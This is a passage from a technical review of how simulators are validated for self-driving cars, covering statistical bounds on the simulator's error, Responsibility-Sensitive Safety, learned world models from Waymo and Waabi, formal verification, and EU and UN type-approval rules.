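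Even for unchanged software, 1% is far too high for driving. If each run is a ten-second encounter, an hour of continuous encounters contains 360 runs, and the gap could exceed the bound 3.6 times. Most of these gaps would not cause an accident, because most encounters leave plenty of room. But to show that this happens no more than once per billion hours, engineers would need about a trillion paired runs, which would take 3 billion hours, the same time as testing the car on the road without a simulator.

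Engineers need fewer paired runs if few encounters are dangerous. If only one encounter per 1,000 hours is close enough for the gap to matter, the gap can be allowed to exceed the bound in one such encounter out of a million, and engineers need 3 million paired runs of close encounters. At the pace of the Californian track tests, a crew of eight would need 120,000 half days to do them. Mobileye's conclusion is therefore nearly right for this kind of evidence, even though the engineers are comparing paths instead of accidents.

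### Bounds that could survive an update

A bound on the simulator's error would remain valid after the driving software is updated if it held for every action in every state. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) calculate such a bound on the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator that stands in for reality. The bound depends on the state and the action, so it can be loose for hard cornering and tight for driving straight. They sample states so densely that every possible state is near a sampled one, try every permitted action at each sampled state, and add an allowance for how much the error could change between samples.

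The testing required grows very quickly with the number of variables in the model. With 100 values for each of three variables and ten possible actions, there are 10 million combinations to try. A car and two pedestrians need about ten variables, which makes 10^21 combinations. The simulator is also random, so engineers have to test each combination repeatedly. A controller based on an earlier bound that ignored this randomness hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new bound limits the average error in each state, so the error in a single run can still exceed it.

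Another option is to test the new version in the real world and use the simulator to get more information from a small number of tests. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs real tests with simulations of the same situations. If the paired results are correlated, a large number of extra simulations can show whether the real tests happened to include unusually easy or difficult situations, and the method corrects the average of the real results accordingly. With a correlation of 0.9, it needs only about a fifth as many real tests for the same precision.

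Paired simulated and real tests of an old version are weak evidence about a new one, and a new version has few real tests at first. *X4Val* (2026), from Nvidia and Stanford, learns from simulations and older versions' records without requiring such pairs. It reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, about as much as running 60% more real tests would.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee, which holds however bad the simulators are. The method treats estimation as a series of bets, each on the next real result. The simulators influence the size of the bets, but only real results count as evidence, so a misleading simulator makes the estimated range wider but not invalid. In the paper's experiments, the range was on average about half as wide as with other methods.

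These methods avoid Mobileye's objection because the real tests use the software the company wants to release. But they cannot make up for a shortage of real tests when accidents are extremely rare. A fivefold reduction would still leave 600 million of the 3 billion hours, and Luo and colleagues say that rare, severe outcomes need separate work.

### Proving safety from assumptions about other drivers

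Mobileye's solution is to do without the simulator. In the same paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model consisting of explicit rules for careful driving. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or take the right of way by force. It should be careful where it cannot see far, and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

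For a car following another in the same lane, the rules become a minimum distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it must then brake at at least b. The front car brakes at most at B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

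Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 21 metres and speeds up to 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in 2.8 seconds. This is about three times the 18.3 metres in the earlier two-car example, which assumed a quicker response, harder braking and no acceleration.

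The rear car may drive in any way while the distance is above the minimum. Once the distance falls below the minimum, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or more until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that no collision can happen during such an episode, and none can happen between episodes because the distance is then safe. By induction, the rear car never hits the front car. With several cars nearby, the rear car calculates the limit for each one separately and applies the strictest.

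This is still a proof about a world model, but the model fits on one page, and the proof applies to any driving software that follows the rule. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post that defends provable safety against its critics, suggests enforcing the rules through run-time verification. A developer could then replace the neural network without redoing the proof.

Part of this advantage comes from a narrower specification. RSS proves only that a car won't cause an accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot prevent every accident. In the slip-road example, the single-lane rule lets the front car brake at up to B at any time, and makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. The new version would therefore comply with the rule even though it has six times as many accidents as the old one.

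O'Kelly and colleagues object to any proof that depends on deciding who is to blame. They give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry, and argue that whether this is correct depends on how much it endangers others. Mobileye's fifth rule partly addresses this objection, because it requires the car to avoid the lorry if it can do so without causing another accident. But the rule doesn't specify how much risk to other people is acceptable to avoid the lorry.

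### When the assumptions are false

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 5 metres shorter. A rear car that was following exactly 56.5 metres behind, accelerated while responding and then braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it at 23 km/h. Most self-driving cars would brake harder than this minimum and stop in time.

A mistake about the rear car's own braking is much more serious. If the rear car reaches a patch of ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road, the minimum distance is 117 metres. If the gap is only 56.5 metres, the rear car hits the front one at 56 km/h. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) raises this kind of problem, in which road conditions can make a situation dangerous even though every car has followed the rules. It adds that setting a parameter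 to a "worst" case that is true only most of the time merely hides the uncertainty.

As in the earlier two-car example, more pessimistic parameters require a longer gap. If B were infinite, the minimum distance at 20 m/s would be 81.5 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a company wanting to rule out every rear-end collision would have to assume that each car ahead brakes like a racing car. It argues for limits that are reasonable and foreseeable, adjusted to what each society expects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

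The proof also assumes that the car's sensors correctly locate everything around it. If they detect the front car's braking half a second late, the response time rises from 1 to 1.5 seconds and the minimum distance from 56.5 to 73.4 metres. Mobileye proposes to control sensor errors with separate sensing systems and about 100,000 hours of recorded data. If each of two systems fails once in 30,000 hours, independently of the other, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Heavy rain or low sun could affect both systems at once, so engineers also need to test the assumption of independence.

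*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* shows how such assumptions accumulate. The post first said that accidents would happen only if sensors were wrong, as long as other cars followed the law or the rules. Later edits added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing, other illegal acts, lightning, and meteors.

### Measuring how other drivers behave

There seems to be little published evidence on how often real drivers exceed the limits that RSS assumes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, treats the parameters as fixed values that people choose from traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of nearby traffic, instead infers acceleration and braking limits from recorded trajectories, because these limits vary with weather, road surface, vehicle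 and driving style.

For highways, *SafeCast* uses a response time of 0.8 seconds, which would reduce the minimum distance in the example from 56.5 to 50 metres. It is meant to make forecasts more realistic and less cautious, so it is weak evidence for a safety proof, which depends on how often a driver will brake harder than the inferred limit. Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies. By the calculation for 300 runs, if the limit is set at the hardest braking in 300 independent recordings, drivers might still brake harder in up to 1% of similar encounters.

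For braking, engineers can use physics instead. Ordinary road tyres can't slow a car much faster than about 10 m/s², even on dry tarmac, and setting B to 10 adds only 5 metres to the minimum distance. Physics sets no comparable limit on when a driver will pull out of a side road or a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

Software updates can affect these behavioural limits too. If a new version leaves larger gaps, more drivers may cut into them, and recordings of traffic around the old version would not show this. But RSS makes the problem easier to detect than a detailed simulator does, because it depends on a short list of measurable limits. A company can start counting how often other drivers exceed these limits as soon as the new version is on the road, without waiting for an accident.

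## Learned world models as driving simulators

Mobileye proves safety from a short list of assumptions, so it doesn't need to validate a simulator. Other developers instead train neural networks on recorded drives to serve as simulators. Such a learned world model takes the recent sensor data and the car's next action, and generates what the sensors would record next.

Engineers can test the tyre model of an engineered simulator on its own, but a fully learned simulator has no separate tyre model to test. What it has learned about grip is spread across a huge number of numerical weights, which also encode what it has learned about shadows and cyclists. Many simulators combine the two approaches, using neural networks for the sensor data and ordinary equations for the vehicle.

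### Reconstructing a scene or generating a new one

Some neural simulators reconstruct a scene from a recorded drive. They fit a three-dimensional model to the camera images, for example as a cloud of small coloured blobs (3D Gaussian splatting), and then draw the scene from new camera positions. Engineers can hold back some of the recorded images and check whether the simulator reproduces them. But the method fails when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the cameras did not record what is there.

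Generative simulators produce a new future. Engineers can start one at a recorded moment, give it the actions the car really took, and compare the result with the recording. Even a perfect simulator will not always match the recording, because a pedestrian who waited at the kerb might equally well have crossed. Engineers therefore need to compare many recordings. If they give the simulator actions the car did not take, they have no recording to compare the result with.

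| Part of the simulation | Reconstructed scene | Generated future |
|---|---|---|
| Images along the recorded route | A recording can check them frame by frame | A recording can check them if the car repeats its recorded actions |
| Images away from that route | Only where the cameras saw enough of the scene | Only for plausibility |
| The car's own motion | Usually a separate model, which engineers can test on its own | Only for recorded actions |
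| Other people's reactions | Only for recorded actions | Only for recorded actions |

### Waymo's generated worlds

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, uses a generative simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). Genie 3 generates interactive scenes at 24 frames per second and keeps them consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Waymo's version generates lidar readings as well as camera images. Waymo's engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or make the car drive differently. For example, they can return to a moment when the car gave way and see whether it could safely have gone first.

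The main attraction is the range of situations that can be simulated. Most driving simulators of this kind learn only from what their developer's own fleet has recorded, but Genie 3 also learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo can therefore simulate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road without anyone building the scene by hand. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own cars' sensors would have recorded.

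These rare scenes are also the hardest to check. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model to produce lidar readings to go with the images. If the fleet has never encountered an elephant, nobody can compare the simulated laser reflections with real ones. The missing comparison probably matters little for testing whether the car stops for a large animal in plain view, but much more for testing how far away it would detect one at night.

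Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of the simulator's error. The company says internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date", according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. In the same article, the robotics professor Missy Cummings calls it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build and to validate world models. Waymo pointed to its safety record. It says its cars had a tenth as many serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles as human drivers would have had. This is good evidence about the cars but only indirect evidence about the simulator, because software can have an excellent road record even if the simulator is flawed, as long as developers catch its mistakes in road tests.

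### What Waabi's 99.7% measures

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, has published a figure for its simulator. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a "realism score" of 99.7%. Waabi recreates a real drive in the simulator, lets the same version of the driving software drive from the same starting point, and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

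This is a better test than comparing how often the real and simulated trucks brake hard because, as Urtasun points out, they could brake equally often for different reasons. It also tests the whole system in a closed loop, so errors in the sensors, computer delays and vehicle motion can all show up in the path.

In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun explains the figure to mean that when a truck advances 30 metres at 30 m/s, the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 cm. The company starts a new comparison about every 20 seconds, because no simulator can follow real traffic for long. At the same ratio, the gap after 20 seconds and 600 metres would be 2 metres. The score doesn't distinguish between a 2-metre error along the lane, which rarely matters on an open motorway, and a 2-metre error sideways, which would put the truck partly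 in the next lane.

An average over a long, fast drive can also hide the few seconds that matter. Suppose the real truck drives at 30 m/s for 18 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² for the last two, while the simulated truck never brakes. They end up 8 metres apart, with the simulated truck travelling 8 m/s faster. If the score divides the gap by the distance travelled and averages over the 20 seconds, the simulation still scores more than 99.9%. Averaging over many drives has a similar effect. If 99% of them score 99.8%, the remaining 1% could score only 90% and the average would still be 99.7%.

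The five drives Urtasun describes are all routine motorway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for merging traffic or taking an exit. They score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and average 99.4%. TTNews reports that the full set contains many thousands of snippets and includes hard braking, but the company has not published separate scores for different situations. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival company Wayve, called the match "a strong result" but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

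Even a large set of such snippets contains very few dangerous situations. Ten thousand drives of 600 metres add up to about 3,700 miles, while by Urtasun's figures human drivers have a life-threatening accident about once in 10 million miles. Safety drivers make the shortage worse, because when one takes over to prevent a crash, the recording shows what the person did and not what the software would have done. The score is therefore good evidence for ordinary motorway driving, but Waabi wants to use the simulator mainly for events that the comparisons almost never include.

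Waabi also tests these events by adding simulated hazards to a real truck's sensor data while the truck drives. The truck's motion and most of the sensor data are then real. In the model-car experiment described earlier, this kind of test produced the same number of failures as real obstacles did. The method still relies on the simulated hazard looking and behaving like a real one.

In early 2025 Waabi planned to remove the drivers from its trucks that year, with its simulator as an important part of the safety evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that the trucks in Texas still had safety drivers in January 2026 because Waabi was waiting for Volvo to finish validating the vehicle. Nichols (2026) reports in *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* that by September the chief operating officer considered the trucks ready and expected deployment by 2027. Since Waabi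 attributes the delay to the truck, the delay is not evidence against the simulator. Waabi is also expanding into robotaxis, for which it would need new comparisons because motorway drives contain few pedestrians and junctions.

### The gap in what drivers did

In July 2026, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich argued in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a learned simulator has to pass its own test before anyone uses it to test driving software. Engineers usually use a simulator they trust to test software they don't yet trust. The researchers say that a generative simulator reverses this because the simulator is now the unverified part, although the driving software still needs testing too.

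Their main concern is what they call the action-coverage gap. The simulator learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a. But its training data contain only the actions that drivers chose in each situation. When new software chooses a different action, the simulator has to extrapolate.

Suppose the recordings include a million cases of a pedestrian stepping into the road, and the driver brakes in all but ten. The simulator then has almost no examples of what happens if the car keeps going. If new software fails to detect the pedestrian, the simulator may well generate a future in which the pedestrian gets across anyway, because that is how nearly every recording ended. That error would hide the fault the test should find. Ericsson's planner had a milder version of this problem, since live networks had almost no records of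 cells sleeping at noon.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes the problem as one of correlation and causation. A model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to predict what happens if visibility gets worse during a drive. Drivers usually slow down in fog, for example, so recordings of fog contain little about what happens when a car doesn't slow down.

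Oefinger and colleagues go too far when they call a generative simulator's error "immeasurable". Engineers can measure it for recorded actions, and could measure it for some unusual ones by performing them on a test track. Urtasun says that Waabi's paired method also works for black-box simulators. The paper also makes engineered simulators look better than they are, since the digital copy of the Californian test track was too inaccurate to support guarantees. If the simulated drivers in an engineered simulator are trained on recorded traffic, they have the same gap in the actions their data covers. Engineered simulators differ from generative ones because engineers can test a tyre model with braking commands no driver has ever used, without retesting the rest of the simulator.

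### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for generative simulators, each of which requires the ones below it. These levels rank what developers have shown about a simulator's results, while the Guaranteed Safe AI levels rank models by how far people can inspect them.

| Level | What the developer has to show | What a test result then supports |
|---|---|---|
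| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays stable | Nothing about safety |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | Still nothing about reality |
| L2 | Responses match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside them | A result inside those limits |
| L3 | Engineers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the driving software | An explanation of failures at and beyond the limits |
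| L4 | Results inside the limits correlate with real results | A safety argument, inside the limits |

L2 requires a domain of validity, which is harder to define for a learned simulator because its limits depend on the training data. Engineers can state the speed up to which a tyre model holds, but nobody can specify exactly which street scenes resemble a million hours of video. The paper suggests detecting unfamiliar inputs statistically or by checking whether several trained models disagree, but acknowledges that no general method yet does this reliably. An update to the driving software can also invalidate the statistical methods' guarantees, as described earlier.

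L4 may be too weak for a safety claim, because a simulator's results can correlate with real ones without being accurate. Suppose ten versions of the driving software fail 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of real tests, and the failure rate in simulation is exactly half the real rate each time. The correlation is perfect, so the simulator can be used to choose the best version, but it misses half of all failures. A developer would also have to report how often the software passes a test in simulation but fails it in reality.

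### Better video, worse driving

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two openly available research models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 short scenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. Each model received a commanded path and generated a video. A separate neural network then estimated from the video which manoeuvre the car performed and what path it followed.

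| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video, standard measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Difference from real video, measure more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
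| Longest time with an average path error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was more realistic on both measures, although the difference on the standard one was only about 5%. Epona followed commands much better. Both models beat the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight manoeuvres, so they do respond to actions. But a developer who chose between them on video realism would have picked the one that followed commands less often.

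Neither model is close to good enough for a braking test. A car at 15 m/s that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² takes 3 seconds to stop. Vista exceeds the permitted error in about half that time, and Epona stays within it barely long enough. Both were also poor at starting and stopping, the manoeuvres such a test depends on.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The network that estimated the paths is wrong by 0.77 metres on average on real video, though that is much smaller than the difference between the models. The researchers scored existing Vista videos but generated the Epona ones themselves, with software that translated the commands. They also compared each video with the command and not with a real car, so neither model has reached L2. Two models are enough to show that a model can produce realistic video without following commands accurately, but not how often this happens.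 Waymo's simulator may be far better than either, but outsiders would need access to it to run the same test.

### Proofs about a learned camera

A few researchers have tried to prove that a controller is safe in a learned world model. Their models are much smaller than Waymo's and replace only the camera. For instance, a network takes the car's distance from an obstacle and generates the image the camera would record. Ordinary equations still describe how the car moves, so these models largely avoid the action-coverage gap.

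The proof works with ranges instead of single values. Engineers divide the possible starting conditions into small cells, such as distances from 30 to 30.6 metres combined with speeds from 15 to 15.3 m/s. For each cell, a program calculates the range of values each pixel in the network's image could take, then the range of braking commands the controller could give, then the range of distances and speeds at the next time step. It repeats this until the end of the test. If the ranges never include a collision, every start in the cell is safe in the model. The ranges are wider than they need to be, so the program may fail to prove that a safe cell is safe.

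*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that generates exactly one image for each state. Earlier image generators also took random numbers as input, and nobody knew which range of these numbers corresponded to real conditions. Removing the random inputs gave tighter proofs, but also removed variation in light and weather from the images. The researchers trained the network partly to generate images that the controller would respond to as it does to real ones. This makes the model more accurate for that controller, but a new controller might need a new model.

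Geng and colleagues tested controllers on three simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. To extend the proof from the world model to the original system, they compared the paths of the two and widened the proof's final ranges by a margin that the gap between the paths should exceed in at most 5% of runs. This reduced the share of successful starting cells they could verify from 85% to 13% for the pole, but only from 96% to 94% for a car climbing a hill, where small errors matter less. The "real" system in these tests was a standard simulation with computer-drawn images. A later version of the paper adds a braking car, but its certificates apply only to the learned model, and it leaves extending them to the real system for future work.

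Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restore the variation in a form that people can interpret. Their network has adjustable inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of those conditions. The controller has to stop a car before it reaches a stationary obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel colour images. Of 10,000 starting cells, the program proved 4,677 safe and found a collision in 3,498. After 550 hours on a powerful graphics processor, it had not settled the other 1,825, nearly all of which it had not yet analysed.

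Most of the collisions are unavoidable. The cells cover every combination of speed up to 30 m/s and distance up to 60 metres, and the simulated car can brake at no more than about 7.9 m/s². Even with full braking from the first instant, the car would hit the obstacle from roughly 32% of these starting conditions.

The 4,677 successes are valid proofs, but they depend on the learned camera. For a proof to apply to a real car, the network would have to be able to generate every image the car's camera might record in a given state. Akinwande and colleagues state that nothing formally connects the network's images to those from a real camera. They trained and tested the network on images from a driving simulator, and its output scored 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, so a proof with this network doesn't strictly cover even that simulator.

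To make the system easier to verify, the researchers replaced the original network that estimates distance with a simpler one, which raised the average error from 17 cm to 38 cm. In about ten hours of computing, the program verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only ten with the original. These methods are far from able to verify a model that generates whole streets in high resolution, with other road users who react to the car.

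### Where learned simulators have the advantage

Learned models are strongest at imitating sensors and people, which is what engineered simulators do worst. A network trained on real sensor data could reproduce effects that engineers never thought to include, such as glare, dirt on a lens or a blurred pedestrian. A model trained on footage of millions of cyclists will probably also predict their behavior better than hand-written rules do.

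Learned world models can also take much less work to extend to new places, since Waymo can start from a single dashcam video instead of surveying a site as Fremont and colleagues did. A developer can therefore look for failures on many more kinds of street, including failures that no engineer would have thought to test for.

Using the same simulator to approve software for road use is much harder to justify. Developers improve a learned simulator by retraining it, which can change its behaviour everywhere, so they would have to repeat the paired tests after updating either the simulator or the driving software. In an engineered simulator, by contrast, they can replace the camera model without changing the tyre model.

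Combining the two approaches is probably the best option for now. A simulator can use equations for the vehicle and a neural network for the sensors, so engineers can still test the brakes separately and compare the generated images with recordings. They would still need a model of how other people react to the car, and neither approach has good evidence of how people would react to actions no car has yet taken in traffic.

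## What regulators require of simulation in approving automated vehicles

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before selling a new type of car. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 extended this system to fully automated vehicles. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the guidance from the Commission's research service, calls it the first legislation of its kind in the world. Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence alongside tests on tracks and public roads, but the simulator first has to go through a credibility assessment, a structured review of whether the evidence for the simulator is good enough for the decision that rests on it.

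Much of this follows earlier work at UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international talks on vehicle rules. UNECE's *VMAD Master Document* (2021) dealt with the credibility of virtual testing. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the UN method as having five pillars: simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

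### What the manufacturer has to document

The manufacturer collects its evidence in a "simulation handbook", which it must keep up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The table lists the main contents that the 2022 text requires.

| Subject | What the manufacturer has to document |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the simulated tests are meant to show, and how much harm a wrong result could do |
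| Limits | The modelling assumptions, the limits that follow from them, and the range of each scenario parameter |
| People | Why it trusts the team that validates the simulator and the team that runs the tests |
| Data | Where the validation data came from, how good they are, and how engineers calibrated the models |
| Code verification | Checks for logical and numerical faults, estimates of numerical error, and which inputs affect the result most |
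| Validation | Comparisons with the real world on stated metrics, and why the remaining mismatch is acceptable |
| Uncertainty | How errors in the inputs, parameters and model structure affect the results |

A simulator's purpose determines how thoroughly its credibility must be assessed. A simulator that only helps engineers choose track tests may need no assessment, while one that replaces tests of braking for pedestrians needs a full one. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest a NASA scale on which a simulator's influence is lowest if there is ample test data for the real system and highest if nobody has tested that system or a similar one. This is sensible, but it means a simulator needs the most evidence where there is the least data to check it against.

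Code verification cannot guarantee that a simulator behaves realistically, because even perfect code can implement an unrealistic model. A simulated pendulum without friction, for example, would swing forever. The regulation therefore overstates what verification can do when it describes it as assurance against unrealistic behaviour for inputs that nobody can test.

An even more demanding validation rule requires the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validation scope. A safety proof would need this, but the regulation gives no method for showing it.

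### Who sets the tolerance

The regulation sets no numerical tolerance between simulated and physical tests. The manufacturer chooses the metrics, such as the detection rate or the moment braking begins. It also chooses how closely the results have to match, and must justify that tolerance for the purpose of the test. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that simulators vary so much that it is practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every combination.

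They have a point, since an error of 20 cm matters more in a car park than on an open motorway. But two manufacturers could comply with the same rule while one allows errors of 10 cm and the other allows errors of a metre. Whether the authority would accept both depends on how well each manufacturer justifies its limit.

The regulation treats the overall safety target in the same way. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit, based on EU accident data, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours is a hundred times stricter.

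### A pedestrian in a car park

One of the EU's track tests takes place in a parking facility, where a pedestrian dummy emerges from behind an obstruction and crosses the vehicle's path at 5 km/h. For conditions that the tests leave out, the manufacturer has to satisfy the authority by other means that the vehicle is safe. Suppose a manufacturer passes the track test with a real car and wants to use simulation for pedestrians who walk faster or slower or appear from behind other obstacles. (The figures below are only an illustration.)

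The manufacturer first states the intended use and its limits. The simulations will cover car speeds up to 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), pedestrians walking at 3 to 8 km/h, and a dry concrete floor, but not running children or a wet floor near the entrance. A wrong result could kill someone, so the simulator needs a full assessment. In the terms proposed by Ciuffo and colleagues, the manufacturer is asking for "partial credit", because physical tests still cover part of the range. With "full credit", simulation would replace the physical tests.

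The manufacturer documents the training of both teams and stores the exact version of the simulator. A car that brakes from 3 m/s at a constant 6 m/s² stops in 0.75 metres, so engineers check that the simulator gives this distance and that a shorter time step doesn't change it. If the simulator uses random numbers, they must be able to repeat any run exactly.

For validation, the engineers run 60 paired tests with a real car and a dummy. They compare when the car detects the dummy, when it starts to brake and where it stops. Suppose the simulated car detects the dummy up to 0.1 seconds too early, and the real brakes sometimes slow the car at only 5 m/s² instead of 6. At 3 m/s, the real car's later detection adds up to 0.3 metres to its stopping distance, and the weaker braking adds 0.15. The error in the sensor model therefore matters twice as much as the error in the brake model. The required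 sensitivity analysis should produce this kind of result.

The two errors add up to 0.45 metres, so the manufacturer counts a simulated run as safe only if the car stops at least that far from the pedestrian. The regulation requires safety margins that reflect the uncertainty but lets the manufacturer choose their size.

The authority then reads the handbook and may repeat some of the simulated runs with a real car. If it picks 20 simulated passes at random and all 20 are safe in reality, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the passes are wrong. It can accept the simulated results inside the stated limits, but the manufacturer would need new evidence to use the simulator for a wet floor.

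### Who judges the result

The national approval authority makes the final decision, but the regulation gives it a lot of freedom in how to check the simulator. It must assess the manufacturer's documents, and it "may" carry out physical tests of the complete simulator. The authority could therefore accept a simulator without itself comparing any simulated run with reality.

One sentence about the expertise of the manufacturer's staff is ambiguous. The authority must not "substitute its judgment" on that expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this means the authority must form its own opinion, but the drafters may have meant the opposite, that it must not overrule the manufacturer.

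Manufacturers may also reuse results from earlier credibility assessments. This saves much work if only the dashboard display has changed, but it is risky after an update that makes the car behave differently. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest a scale that gives a new simulator release less credit the more its structure or use has changed. New driving software can amount to a new use even if the simulator is unchanged. An auditor who compares only simulator versions would miss this.

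### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations established a global technical regulation on automated driving. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US were among those that voted for it and that three countries abstained. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the rules the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

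The Forum adopted a parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, under an older agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. As of early December 2026, the regulation is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted six months after the notice of 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. It could take effect at the end of January 2027.

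Both texts require simulation, track tests and road tests, together with a safety case and monitoring after deployment. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports an explanation from the drafting group's co-chair from Japan that the texts rely more on management and monitoring duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a brief by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft also put significant weight on the credibility of testing. UNECE's *ADS* (2024) records an earlier proposal to make the UN's guidelines on simulators binding.

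An assessor can run "confirmatory" tests of the manufacturer's claims. According to the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a note explaining the draft, these tests may be virtual if they stay within what the simulator can do. Repeating a test in the manufacturer's simulator can reveal a misreported result or the use of the wrong version, but not that the simulated sensor detects pedestrians too early, because the repeat will contain the same error.

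UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that the manufacturer repeat any confirmatory test that gives a poor result. If the second result is the same, the manufacturer would have to develop a remedy. If it differs, the manufacturer and the authority would discuss why and agree on what to do next. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, would also let the authority ask for evidence on scenarios that the manufacturer had left out.

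Officials are still working out how to apply the texts. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an implementation workshop that first met on 15 October 2026. It also lists a British paper identifying requirements that have no provision for assessing them, and a Commission paper about further work on credibility and testing. Japan wants the group to consider driving systems that consist of a single AI model. Such a model may not produce a separate output when it detects a pedestrian. Without that output, engineers could not compare simulated and real detection times as in the car park example.

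### Emergency braking and driver assistance

Rules for ordinary cars are also beginning to allow simulation. UNECE's *UN R152* (2024) records the adoption of an amendment to the emergency-braking regulation that permits virtual testing as an alternative to physical tests. According to UNECE, when France presented an earlier version in January 2023, Japan's expert warned that validating the simulations might take more physical tests than the regulation already required. This objection is serious because the regulation sets only a few tests. Simulation becomes worthwhile when one validated simulator can cover many car models or many variations of a test.

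The UN rule on systems that assist a driver with steering and speed has an annex on the credibility of simulators. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to base virtual testing in other vehicle rules on the automated-driving regulation rather than the emergency-braking one. According to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), they still had to agree on how to treat uncertainty, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need.

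### The United States and Euro NCAP

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no federal authority has to approve a simulator before a car goes on sale. The US vote for the global regulation did not change this. In January 2026, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason.

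NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on a list of possible chapters, including one on safety cases and one on verification and validation with advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended, so the complete guidance is unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027. Manufacturers would not have to follow it, although its treatment of simulation might still matter in court after a crash.

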